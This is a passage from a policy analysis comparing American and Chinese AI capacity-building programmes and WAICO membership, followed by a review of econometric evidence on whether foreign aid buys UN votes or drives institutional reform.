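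The two offers may differ more in the dependence they create. Wan wants China to promote open-source models and small ones that run on modest equipment, and to teach local staff to maintain systems during installation. Recipients could keep using such models whatever happens in Beijing. IFP recommends that Washington favour cloud services run by American companies, partly because the provider can see basic patterns of use and can "revoke access if necessary". In Farrell and Newman's terms, the first power would create a panopticon and the second a chokepoint. IFP also praises such services for their "stickiness", since subscriptions tie a company's income to "long-term dependence on American infrastructure".

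IFP has good reasons for wanting that control, including keeping advanced chips out of the wrong hands, and it advises the government rather than speaking for it. China's approach could also create dependence, though of a milder kind, because open-source models have switching costs too and countries without the computers to run them cannot benefit. Wan proposes sharing computing power with those countries, but the provider could withdraw it.

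There is also little evidence of what China has delivered. With its July plan, the planning commission published ten case studies of Chinese cooperation on AI. It chose the cases itself, so they show what China considers a success but little about the average project. A count of the courses that local teachers still run after the Chinese instructors leave would be more useful.

### Who joined WAICO

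The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) gives China's efforts a permanent base in Shanghai. Under the founding agreement, a Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council may admit observers and set up working groups. WAICO's three priorities are building capacity, matching countries that need AI projects with others that can supply them, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. The matching could bring a good deal of business to Chinese companies, which have more to supply than those of most other members.

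Eight countries joined the 29 founding members at the end of July 2026: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows that only Brunei and Togo sent ministers for this second round. Diplomats already posted to China signed for the other six, so joining took those countries little effort.

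SESEC's list from early August has 16 members in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include longtime partners of China such as Pakistan and Laos, but also Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa. No member of the Group of Seven has joined, nor have India, Nigeria or Egypt.

The list also shows that countries feel little obligation to choose a side. Kenya is the only country that belongs to both WAICO and the international testing network. Kenya, Senegal and South Africa, which host AI4D's three policy hubs, were all founding members of WAICO. AI4D's British and Canadian money evidently did not keep them from joining, and there is no sign that it was meant to. GPPi names Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya as likely targets of the American exports programme, and all three had signed China's agreement a month before.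 The American rules on countries of concern apply to suppliers, so membership of WAICO does not in itself stop a country from buying.

These countries can take both a Chinese course and an American package and compare them, unlike the recipient in the bargaining example, which could take only one offer. They will lose some of that freedom if the two kinds of system do not work together, or if the United States begins to penalise WAICO's members.

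Basu, a critic of the state-centred norms that China promotes, wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions. That was fair when WAICO was still a proposal with no members, but the July signings have made it out of date. Most of the 37 signatories are developing countries, and several are large democracies that do not need Beijing's approval.

They do not prove that these countries accept China's norms. The 2024 resolution had almost four times as many co-sponsors as WAICO had members in August, which suggests that many countries prefer the idea of capacity-building to joining an organisation based in Shanghai. Membership has so far committed governments to little. When SESEC wrote, WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, and had not had time to ask its members for anything difficult. Better evidence of support would be money from members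 other than China, or a vote in which they backed a Chinese standard over one they had previously used.

### Two meanings of sovereignty

Both governments tell recipients that their help will strengthen "AI sovereignty", and critics of each think the promise is narrower than it sounds.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made the American case at a summit in India in February 2026. "Real AI sovereignty means owning and using best-in-class technology", he said, as quoted in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). On this view, a country gains more control over its future by adopting good systems quickly than by trying to build everything itself. It can keep sensitive data at home, and its companies can contribute to the package. Kratsios denied wanting to lock anyone in to one supplier and rejected global governance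 of AI as a form of centralised control. That rejection seems to conflict with an executive order meant to spread American governance models worldwide, though the administration could say that countries would adopt them by choice.

Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, argues that the American offer gives partners control over only the last stage. A partner can decide how to configure a system and what rules govern its use, but the chips, the most advanced models and much of the cloud remain under American control. Many governments want sovereignty because they fear that Washington will change the rules or restrict access. Chavez counted about 40 government-backed projects for sovereign AI in 2024 and nearly 130, in more than 50 countries, by January 2026. Chavez formerly held policy posts at Google and Microsoft, so the criticism is unlikely to come from hostility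 to American technology. Several companies that answered the Commerce Department's questions about the programme also worried that the American government might interrupt their customers' service.

Storing data at home solves only part of the problem, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. A customer can limit what the company can produce by encrypting the data and keeping the keys, but the authorities keep their legal power to demand it.

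Events since February have mostly supported Chavez. The April call for proposals excluded Chinese open-weight models from the packages, although the freedom to combine models is central to many partners' idea of sovereignty. GPPi notes that Washington later imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and then lifted them. On 19 November, three days after the 33 consortia were announced, a new rule on advanced chips took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because of the risk that they will end up in China.

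That risk may well be real. But the rule exempts chips going to companies headquartered in the United States, if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one can, and Brazil's government has little say in this. The rule gives the American government more control over how Brazil obtains computing power, while American diplomats promote AI packages there.

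Chavez accepts that some gap is unavoidable while the United States leads in AI, and that control over the last stage will satisfy some countries. As a modest remedy, Chavez proposes contracts that specify when Washington may suspend a service and that let customers move their systems elsewhere. These terms would reduce American leverage somewhat, but they might also attract customers, since a government that fears interruption may keep an American system out of anything important even if it buys one.

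China's case starts from the equality of states. WAICO's agreement promises respect for national sovereignty and different civilisations. Wan wants developing countries to take common positions at the UN and in WAICO so that a few countries no longer dominate rule-making. Wan also opposes technical standards that shut others out and the misuse of export controls. After the November chip rule, officials in Brasília or Jakarta may find the point about export controls persuasive.

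The objection to state-centred norms is that they protect governments better than citizens. If each state decides which risks are acceptable, a ministry that uses AI to watch its critics can call outside concern interference. Wan's advice that countries develop ethical guidelines suited to their own conditions would allow a careless regulator elsewhere as readily as a careful one in Brazil. A common test of the kind the Network is developing would at least let outsiders compare the two.

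The American programme does not do much for citizens either. Its reviewers consider who will use a system and for what, but they do so to protect American national security. People whose government buys a surveillance tool get no more say over it if it comes from California than from Shenzhen. According to SESEC, it is unclear whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or, in practice, to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. An early sign will be whether WAICO's working groups accept test methods that members such as Kenya have already helped develop elsewhere.

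## Statistical studies: does aid buy political influence?

The AI programmes are too new to test for an effect on votes, so the best evidence comes from decades of aid budgets and UN voting records. Researchers have used these to study two separate questions, whether donors give aid for political reasons and whether the aid changes what recipients do. A donor that rewards a friendly government is acting politically, but it gains no influence if that government would have voted the same way without the aid.

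### What a seat on the Security Council is worth

The cleanest evidence that donors give for political reasons comes from the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorise wars. Five of its 15 members are permanent. The other ten serve two-year terms and cannot stand again immediately, so a small country's vote becomes valuable only for a short time. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares each country's aid during its term with its aid in other years. Comparing members with non-members would mislead, because regional powers such as Brazil serve more often than countries such as Laos and may get different amounts of aid anyway.

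Kuziemko and Werker studied developing countries, using American economic and military aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN development aid from 1960 to 2001. In simplified form, their model is

ln(aid) = country's usual level + level for that year + *b* × membership + other factors

where membership is 1 for a country on the Council and 0 otherwise. Because the model uses the logarithm of aid, membership changes aid by a proportion of e^*b* − 1. For American aid *b* was 0.466, an increase of 59 per cent, or about $16 million a year for a typical member. For UN aid it was 0.075, an increase of 8 per cent or about $1 million. Neither average is very secure. The American figure is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level, and the UN figure could easily be chance.

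The timing is more persuasive. The table converts Kuziemko and Werker's year-by-year estimates into percentages of a country's usual aid.

| Year | American aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | 0% |
| Year of election | +52% | +7% |
| First year on the Council | +55% | +10% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% | +19% |
| First year after the term | +22% | +13% |
| Second year after the term | +16% | +4% |

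Only the doubling of American aid in the second year is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the overall pattern closely follows the term. UN aid probably lags a little because its figures record money paid out, while the American figures record money authorised.

Kuziemko and Werker also sorted years into three groups by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Council members got no extra American aid in the years with the least coverage. In the years with the most, they got nearly 170 per cent more American aid and 53 per cent more UN aid. Countries campaign for seats years ahead, so they cannot arrange to serve during a crisis. Cameroon and Angola, for instance, could not have known that they would be members when Washington wanted support for invading Iraq.

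The 170 per cent increase depends heavily on the years without aid, which were entered as $1. A country that went from no aid to a small programme therefore shows an enormous proportional rise. When Kuziemko and Werker left out those years, the increase in the busiest years fell to 40 per cent, which was still statistically significant.

These results rule out some innocent explanations. The extra aid would not disappear at the end of a country's term if it reflected a gradual rise in the country's standing, or if serving on the Council had given donors a lasting awareness of its needs. Temporary attention is harder to rule out, since a country on the Council gets more news coverage, particularly in the busiest years, and donors might respond to that. But among the UN agencies, only UNICEF's aid clearly rose, by 63 per cent in those years, and every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American.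 Attention alone would not explain why the increase came through the agency Washington controlled most.

Kuziemko and Werker did not test whether the aid changed any votes. They explain that nobody can observe how a member would have voted without the aid. Governments also tend to find out who supports a resolution before putting it to a vote, so most resolutions pass unanimously and some never reach a vote.

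### Extra aid for members that agree

Later researchers at least established which members got the money. In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) collected 36,550 individual votes on 2,530 Council decisions between 1946 and 2015. Using 6,141 yearly observations of American aid, they compared each country with itself over time, much as Kuziemko and Werker had. Aid rose by about 42 per cent for temporary members that voted with the United States every time in a given year, but hardly changed for those that disagreed even once. When they allowed for how often each country had recently sided with Washington in the General Assembly, the increase was still about 33 per cent. This makes the attention explanation much weaker, because a donor moved by news of a country's poverty has no reason to care how it votes.

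Loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, where the United States has the most influence, rose by about 51 per cent for members that always agreed. For the World Bank, though, the difference between these members and the dissenters could be due to chance. Loans from the Islamic Development Bank, to which the United States does not belong, showed no link with voting.

Dreher, Lang and colleagues call their explanation the "dirty-work hypothesis". A president can openly reward a friendly country, but voters and opponents may object to money for an unfriendly one, so Washington gets an international organisation to pay. Consistent with this, countries that regularly received American aid got more of it when they voted with the United States, while countries that had received none got larger IMF and World Bank loans. *Dirty Work and the Domestic Politics of Aid* (Foncillas,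 Kersting and Kilby, 2026) adds that party politics matters too. Friendly countries got extra American aid for their votes only when the president's party controlled Congress, and unfriendly ones got extra World Bank loans only when it did not. Anyone looking for political motives in AI assistance should therefore include help given through the UN or a development bank, as well as direct government help.

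These findings do not settle whether aid changed votes. American aid to Tanzania rose from $38 million to $116 million when the country joined the Council in 1975, and it voted for every resolution the United States supported. Its government may have done so for the money, or it may have agreed with the resolutions and been rewarded for its votes. A new government that wanted better relations with Washington might also change its votes and attract aid at the same time. Dreher, Lang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such hidden causes, especially for voting.

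### Which kinds of aid go with votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly provides far more data, because every member can vote there every year. Its resolutions matter less than the Council's, so donors have less reason to pay for support. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006), in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and separated aid by type. They expected recipient governments to give more political support for money they could spend freely than for a project the donor had designed.

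To test this, they had to account for the possibility that votes attract aid rather than the reverse. They predicted American aid from the aid given by Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, donors they considered indifferent to votes. They then checked whether countries with higher predicted American aid voted with the United States more often. This method, called instrumental variables, is meant to isolate the part of American aid that votes did not cause.

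By this method, general budget support worth 1 per cent of a recipient's GDP raised the share of votes on which the recipient agreed with the United States by about 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 22 per cent. On votes that the State Department considered important, the rise was about 6 points. Aid for specific projects had no significant effect. These results fit the theory that recipients make policy concessions in return for aid they value. But aid from the four smaller donors barely predicted American aid, and the method can give very unreliable results when the predictor is weak. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele call their evidence "strong", but it is not strong evidence that aid caused the change in votes.

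They did not give technical assistance a category of its own. Most training and advice would have counted as project aid, the type with no reliable effect. Kuziemko and Werker's breakdown of UN aid comes closer to isolating technical assistance, because it includes the UN's Regular Programme of Technical Assistance, which spent an average of about $0.9 million a year in each country, roughly the scale of an AI laboratory grant. In the busiest years, Council members got about 15 per cent more from the programme than usual, but the margin of error runs from 9 per cent less to 44 per cent more. This is not evidence that anyone used technical assistance to reward Council members, though it does not rule out a modest reward. The breakdown also shows only where the assistance went, so the effect of technical assistance on votes remains unmeasured.

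Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele repeated their analysis for the other members of the Group of Seven and found no comparable pattern in any of them. These members include Britain and Canada, which fund AI4D. Their past aid gives little reason to expect that they could buy votes with a research programme, even if they wanted to.

Other studies of Assembly voting reach conflicting results. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele list four earlier ones that found aid ineffective at changing votes and six that found a positive link. One reason may be that donors can allocate aid in opposite ways. Donors that reward friends should give the most aid to countries that vote with them, while donors that try to win over doubters should give the most to countries that vote against them. In the second case, a simple correlation would wrongly suggest that aid makes recipients less cooperative. A mixture of the two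 could produce no correlation at all.

*Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly* (Chiou, Hug and Høyland, 2020) describes recent work on each side of the question. In 2015 Carter and Stone used a model in which the recipient votes first and the United States then rewards or punishes it. They concluded that democracies disagreed with Washington more but gave in more often to avoid punishment. Three years later Woo and Chung found that after the Cold War, countries that had moved away from American positions tended to get more aid, which suggests an attempt to win them back. When Chiou and colleagues re-examined Carter and Stone's data and allowed for hidden causes that might affect both the vote and the American response, democracies no longer looked clearly more susceptible to punishment. Their draft is incomplete and they call the results preliminary, but the reanalysis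 shows that a finding about who gives in can depend on a technical assumption.

Luongo (2024) models recipient governments that already agree with a donor but pretend to be less committed so that they get a better offer. Missing a vote is an easy way to do this, and countries that missed Assembly votes did tend to receive more aid later. A government could do the same with AI. It would give up little by joining WAICO, and could then wait to see what the United States offers.

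### Chinese finance and votes

Most Chinese aid is commercial, and researchers have usually explained where it goes by economics rather than politics, but it may also bring political benefits. *Hidden Strings Attached?* (Raess, Ren and Wagner, 2022) found that commercially oriented Chinese aid led recipients to align their foreign policy with China's in the UN General Assembly, despite Beijing's principle of not interfering in other countries' affairs.

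*Chinese official lending, infrastructure development and bilateral political alignment* suggests the opposite. It uses instrumental variables to relate the terms of Chinese loans to African countries' votes. In countries at high risk of debt trouble, higher interest rates were associated with less alignment with China, and longer repayment periods with more. The paper suggests that expensive loans strained relations, while trade and investment may have improved them.

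The two findings can both be true, because a government may be grateful for a power station but resent the repayments. If so, the terms of the aid matter as much as the amount. Free courses for officials create no debt, so they should be less likely to cause resentment than a data centre bought on credit.

### Public opinion near aid projects

Donors may also hope that aid will make ordinary people think better of them. In *Foreign Aid and Soft Power*, Blair, Marty and Roessler (2021) combined opinion surveys from 38 African countries with the locations of Chinese and American projects. They used a spatial version of "difference-in-differences", which compares opinion in places with and without a project. Because donors may choose towns that already like them, the choice of comparison places matters. According to the supplementary materials, they used places where a project was planned to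 estimate what people near a completed project would have thought without it.

American projects appeared to improve people's opinion of the United States and strengthen their attachment to liberal democracy, including their belief that elections matter. Chinese projects did not improve opinion of China and may have harmed it. Oddly, they improved opinion of Britain, France and other former colonial powers. In a 2019 working paper, the same researchers leaned further towards the view that Chinese aid reduces support for China. The published version is more cautious, and the safest reading is that Chinese projects failed to win over people living nearby.

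In *Can Aid Buy Foreign Public Support?*, Wellner, Dreher and colleagues reached a more favourable result for China. They used Gallup World Poll data for 126 countries from 2006 to 2017 and the exact dates when Chinese projects were promised, started and finished. One method compares opinion before and after these dates, and another uses changes over time in how much finance China could offer. They found that projects improved opinion of China in African countries, in countries whose UN General Assembly votes could go either way, and in countries where people already liked the Chinese government.

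The studies of Africa may disagree partly because their samples and surveys differ. Another possible reason is that people can hear of a new railway without living near it. A comparison between nearby places would miss an improvement in opinion of the donor that spread through the whole country with the news, but it would pick up local annoyances such as noise or lost land.

Neither result is strong evidence about AI safety aid. Thousands of people see a road or a clinic, but few would know that a foreign government had paid for a laboratory at the local university. The opinions of the officials and researchers who take part probably matter more, and national polls include too few of them to measure their views.

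### What carries over to AI

The American findings are good evidence that a powerful donor can direct aid to countries whose votes it needs. They are a reason to check whether AI programmes follow the same pattern, but they don't show that they do.

The estimated effects of money on votes are too small to matter for most AI programmes. An AI grant of £1 million a year to a country with a GDP of £50 billion is worth 0.002 per cent of that GDP. If the grant worked like American budget support, it would raise agreement with the donor by 0.00005, or one vote in 20,000. With 100 recorded votes a year in the Assembly, the donor would gain one vote every 200 years.

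However, the cost of expertise can be a poor guide to its value. A warning about a dangerous model might cost the giver almost nothing but be very valuable to a recipient who may have nowhere else to get it. The calculation therefore gives good reason to doubt that small research grants buy votes, but it shouldn't be used to judge privileged access to models or test results.

The speed of aid also matters. American aid to Council members rose in the year of their election, when the United States could still hope to affect their votes. An AI laboratory that took two years to become useful would be ready only as the country was leaving the Council. A quick loan therefore suits a donor who needs a vote soon, while training is better suited to slower forms of influence that none of these studies measured, such as familiarity with the donor's standards.

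The evidence on whether money buys influence applies best where AI assistance comes with expensive equipment. Deals for chips and data centres can be large enough to matter to a national budget, and loans may pay for some of them. Chinese commercial finance is probably the closest precedent for both American and Chinese deals, but studies of its political effects have reached conflicting results.

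### A comparable test for AI programmes

A study of AI assistance could start with the easier question of where the help goes. Researchers could apply Kuziemko and Werker's method and ask whether countries receive more offers when they join the Security Council, or before an important vote on AI, than they do in other years. They would need the date of each offer, since the opening of a laboratory may come years later. To find out whether the help then changes votes, they would need much more:

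- **The help itself:** a list of every programme by giver, recipient and year, with its cost, staff time, type and dates. General aid statistics are too coarse. The OECD's figures on technical cooperation, as UNEP, the UN's environment programme, presents them, have seven broad sectors and none for AI.
- **Countries to compare:** those that applied and failed, refused an offer or were still waiting for a planned programme to start.
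- **Votes by country:** a record from before and after the help, on questions where the giver wanted something the recipient had previously opposed.
- **Other causes:** changes of government, trade, other aid and any AI assistance from a rival.
- **A change in the help that had nothing to do with votes:** for example, a budget cut in the giver's country that ended some programmes and spared others according to their expiry dates.

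Voting data may be the hardest part to obtain. The UN General Assembly's *Technical assistance for economic development* (1948) has a country-by-country record, with 47 votes in favour, none against and six abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *Technical co-operation among developing countries* (1975) passed without a vote, and the 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building was unanimous, so neither can be used to compare countries' positions. Researchers could instead use lists of co-sponsors, or votes on amendments if there were any.

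Even with perfect records, a study might be too small to detect AI4D's influence. The programme had laboratories, open or planned, in 11 African countries by April 2025. Suppose researchers compared these with 11 similar countries, and changes in how often a country agreed with Britain typically varied by 5 percentage points for unrelated reasons. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would be 5 × √(1/11 + 1/11), or about 2.1 points, so the margin of error would be about 4 points either way. The programme would have to change agreement by about 6 points for the study to have a good chance of detecting it. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele estimated an effect that large for budget support worth 1 per cent of GDP, and only on the most important votes.

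Researchers could make the test more sensitive by studying decisions more closely related to the training. They might ask whether countries trained by the United States or China later support proposals on testing AI models from the country that trained them, in WAICO's Council or in international standards committees. There are fewer of these decisions than General Assembly votes, but they are more relevant. The organisations would have to publish each member's position and the earlier drafts so that researchers could see who had changed position. The test would still miss influence that doesn't show up in votes, and researchers would have to ask the officials themselves about it.

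## Studies of reform: do conditions and expert advice change institutions?

AI safety capacity-building is meant to change how a government's officials work, which takes years, whereas a government can change its vote at the UN overnight. Aid agencies have attempted such changes since the 1980s, mainly by attaching conditions to loans and sending experts.

### Why failing programmes got the most attention

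Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, studied World Bank structural adjustment loans completed between 1980 and 1995, which supported reforms such as lowering trade barriers or selling state companies. They used the ratings of the Bank's evaluation department, which reported to the board and not to the managers who made the loans, to classify each programme as a success or failure. The evaluators judged whether the reform had happened, so a government could not pass by meeting only trivial conditions.

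Dollar and Svensson had nearly complete data for 182 loans, of which 36 per cent failed.

| | 117 successful programmes | 65 failed programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Government came to power in a democratic election | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Staff weeks spent preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Staff weeks spent supervising it | 69 | 101 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
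| Size of the loan | $160 million | $153 million |

The failed programmes received almost 50% more supervision than the successful ones. This is more likely because the Bank sent more staff to programmes already in trouble than because supervision made reforms fail.

To separate the two explanations, Dollar and Svensson used a two-stage version of instrumental variables, the method that Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele applied to aid and votes. In simplified form, their model is

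chance of success = *a* + *b* × staff effort + *c* × domestic politics + everything else

"Everything else" can bias a simple estimate of *b*. A sudden crisis, for example, lowers the chance of success and also brings in more staff, which makes staff time look less helpful than it is. In the first stage, Dollar and Svensson therefore predicted each loan's staff time from facts such as the country's region, population and income. These facts influenced how the Bank allocated its staff but had no clear link with success once politics was taken into account. In the second stage, they replaced the actual staff time with the predicted amount, which could not have risen in response to a crisis halfway through.

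Supervision then had no statistically significant link with failure, nor did preparation with success. Dollar and Svensson concluded that efforts to rescue a bad loan were fruitless. That conclusion is too strong, because the second stage made the margins of error about three times as wide, and a moderate benefit from expert help could have gone undetected.

Domestic politics was a better predictor of whether reforms succeeded. A newly elected government had an estimated 95 per cent chance of carrying out its reform, against about 65 per cent for an authoritarian leader who had been in power for 13 years. Frequent government crises and deep ethnic divisions lowered the odds. The political facts alone predicted the result correctly three times out of four. This is only a modest improvement on predicting success every time, which would have been right for 64 per cent of the loans in the table.

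The study has two other weaknesses. The ratings are subjective, although they agree with some harder evidence. By three years after the programmes ended, inflation had fallen about 33 percentage points more where programmes were rated successful than where they were rated failures. More seriously, every reform in the data came with a loan, so Dollar and Svensson could not compare them with reforms that had none, and could not tell whether the loans caused any of the successes. A government that already wants to reform may still find a loan useful, because a public promise to the Bank makes it harder to back down.

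They advise donors to look for reformers instead of trying to create them. This advice is only partly helpful for AI safety, because the greatest danger of cross-border misuse may lie in a country whose government has no interest in reform.

The kind of task also matters. Dollar and Svensson cite research by Deininger and colleagues in which the World Bank's analytical work before a loan was strongly associated with the success of investment projects, but Dollar and Svensson found no such link for reform loans. Equipping a laboratory to test AI models is closer to an investment project, while giving its staff the power to stop a ministry from using a faulty system is a reform. Outside experts probably have much less control over whether that reform happens.

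### Where conditions have worked

The enlargement of the European Union is the best-known success of conditional reform. In 1993 EU leaders told the former communist countries of central and eastern Europe that they could join once they had stable democratic institutions, a working market economy and the ability to apply EU law. Eight of them joined in 2004, after rewriting their laws in areas ranging from banking to food safety. Existing members also lent them civil servants to provide expert help.

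Membership was worth far more than a loan, and the EU granted it only at the end of the accession process. Existing members also had good reason to keep out a country that was not ready, so their threat to refuse was more believable than most donors' threats.

Even so, the EU could not make an unwilling government reform. In 1997 it left Slovakia out of the first round of membership talks because of the undemocratic conduct of Vladimír Mečiar's government, but Mečiar did not give way. Slovakia caught up with its neighbours only after the 1998 election brought in a coalition that wanted to join. Exclusion may have helped the opposition, but the case is still closer to Dollar and Svensson's account than it first looks. The EU also lost much of its leverage once a country had joined. Hungary joined at the same time as Slovakia, and after 2010 its government weakened the courts and the independent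 media despite objections from Brussels.

No AI programme offers anything comparable to membership. Access to advanced chips or unreleased models may come closest for some governments. A giver that grants this access in stages would keep its leverage for longer.

Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, reanalysed data on sub-Saharan African countries and found that aid was positively associated with democracy only after the Cold War. Dunning argues that Western donors' threats became credible when the Soviet Union collapsed, because dictators could no longer turn to Moscow.

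The timing fits, but much else changed around 1990. One-party rule lost its main foreign model, and protesters demanded elections in many African capitals. McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency* also summarises a rival explanation by Gibson and colleagues, in which conditions matter less. They credit the growth of technical assistance, which was less useful than money for rewarding supporters, so rulers had to concede political rights to stay in power.

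Bermeo found a related shift in data from 1973 to 2010. Aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change during the Cold War but, on average, not afterwards. But authoritarian governments of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change. A government whose data centres or minerals matter to the donor's AI industry may be able to do the same today.

### Whether rival givers weaken conditions

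A new rivalry could weaken conditions if the end of an earlier one strengthened them. Hernandez (2015), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, tested this with data on African countries from 1980 to 2013, comparing the number of conditions on each World Bank project with the aid the same country had received from China in the previous year, where figures existed (2000 to 2012). After controlling for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year, Hernandez found that more Chinese aid was associated with fewer World Bank conditions.

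In the abstract of the published version, Hernandez (2017) reports 15 per cent fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. That can't be right, because ten such increases would remove four-fifths of a country's conditions. The model uses the logarithm of aid, so the 15 per cent fall more plausibly corresponds to Chinese aid growing to about 2.7 times its previous level.

The finding is also fragile. It disappears in one version of the model with fewer control variables, though it returns when the model includes aid from China and three Arab donors together. In that version, Kuwaiti aid is associated with more conditions, and at average amounts of aid the Chinese and Kuwaiti effects roughly cancel out. The reduction associated with Chinese aid appeared only in the poorest countries, although Hernandez had expected any reduction to be larger in middle-income countries,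 which have more bargaining power.

The data omit one of the clearest examples of a rival offer. After Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank offered money for reconstruction on condition that the government became more open about its finances. Angola refused and took a $2 billion Chinese loan secured on oil. The database has no World Bank conditions for Angola, and it would not record a country that refused a deal as having fewer conditions anyway. The study could therefore understate how much rival offers matter.

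McLean studied which conditions governments avoid, using 807 World Bank projects approved between 2004 and 2017. Countries that voted more like China at the UN accepted fewer conditions, most clearly on politically sensitive subjects. Voting one standard deviation further from China was associated with about 1.1 more conditions on public administration. Projects with any such conditions had 2.1 on average.

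But a government that votes with China may dislike transparency and would resist these conditions even if China offered it nothing. The number of Chinese aid projects measures a rival offer more directly, and its effect is small. Each extra project was associated with roughly 1 per cent fewer conditions overall and 3 per cent fewer on public administration. McLean also notes that Clark and Dolan found no effect of Chinese aid on how demanding the Bank's conditions were.

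A rival donor therefore probably weakens conditions a little, especially those that threaten the people in power. Losing a few conditions may not affect reform, since the successful and failed programmes that Dollar and Svensson studied had practically the same number of them. Losing a condition matters more when reformers inside the country could have used it against their own government. In AI, a duty to publish audits of police surveillance would be such a condition, and a minister might bargain it away first.

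### Copying the form without the function

A government can also meet a condition in full without changing how it works. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, use the term "isomorphic mimicry", from the sociology of organisations, for copying the outward form of a working institution without its function. This can happen without dishonesty, because a weak ministry may need ten years to produce results but can get a law passed and open an office before the grant runs out.

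In the Solomon Islands, a large foreign mission built a modern courthouse and jail after the violence of the early 2000s. The courthouse was used only twice in its first year, while about 800 cases waited and magistrates seldom visited. Mozambique adopted public finance laws and a computer system that looked better than those of almost any other African country. On a standard set of measures designed by donors, it averaged a B for its rules on paper and a C for what officials did in practice. Officials complained that nobody had asked them what system they needed.

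A 1996 survey of rural schools in several Indian states found 48 per cent of teachers absent. The national government then paid for buildings, new teachers and training. Enrolment rose and school buildings improved, but when the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48 per cent.

Pritchett and colleagues call the result a "capability trap", in which a state's ability to carry out its policies hardly improves despite constant reform. On a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar had reached 2.5 sixty years after independence, a gain of at most 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year. At that rate, they calculate, Myanmar would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's score. For the 15 weakest countries, the same calculation gave an average of 672 years across three such scales.

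These numbers show how slow progress has been, but they are poor forecasts because states do not all improve in a straight line. Singapore, for example, became independent only in 1965. The three cases are even weaker evidence of how common mimicry is, because Pritchett and colleagues chose them from countries they knew well.

Their other idea, "premature load bearing", explains how help can make a weak institution worse. Donors ask a new organisation to do too much too soon. The staff cannot apply the ambitious rules, so they learn to ignore them or to comply only on paper. Once that becomes normal, more training does little good, because it makes staff more capable but the organisation still does not expect them to use what they have learned.

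Donors encourage this when they reward what they can count by the end of the year, such as courses held and laws passed. Most targets in AI4D's first review were of this sort.

Copying is sometimes right. Pritchett and colleagues give the example of vaccines, which work much the same everywhere. Software for testing AI models is probably similar, and few countries would gain by writing their own. But a government can't learn from a foreign template who should be able to halt a welfare algorithm, or how to make a powerful ministry obey.

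### Starting from a local problem

Pritchett and colleagues want reformers to begin with a problem that people in the country already recognise, try different solutions and keep what works there, even if it looks nothing like the foreign model. In related work they call this "problem-driven iterative adaptation". They also see promise in "cash on delivery" aid, in which the donor leaves the method to the government and pays for an agreed result once it has been independently verified.

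For AI, the result might be fewer dangerous answers in Hausa from a hospital's chatbot. The donor would have to keep the test questions secret from the supplier.

Two experiments with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, come close to showing what successful technical assistance looks like. They were research partnerships rather than aid projects, but economists based mainly at American universities worked with the regulator to change how it operated and measured the effects against a comparison group.

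*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Because each factory chose and paid its own auditor, auditors had a reason to report falsely that the factory was within the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

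The second experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) by the same four economists, roughly doubled inspections at randomly chosen factories, but those factories complied only slightly more. The regulator had already been using its own judgment to visit the worst polluters, so the extra, random visits mostly found smaller violations, which it rarely punished.

Both experiments involved the same regulator, and correcting a known fault in its system did more than increasing its activity. AI testing has a similar fault wherever developers choose and pay the people who test their models, and a regulator could try the same correction. But Gujarat's regulator already had legal powers, inspectors and factories that were familiar with it, so a new institute would probably take longer to get results.

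The first experiment supports starting from a local problem, but an experiment with nurses in the Indian state of Rajasthan shows that this is not enough if the people in charge do not want to keep a solution that works. Pritchett and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of persistent failure. Nurses at village health centres were often absent, so a local charity monitored their attendance and the state health administration agreed to punish those who stayed away. As Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster reported in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008), attendance improved at first. Then the administration began to excuse more and more absences, and after about 16 months the improvement was gone.

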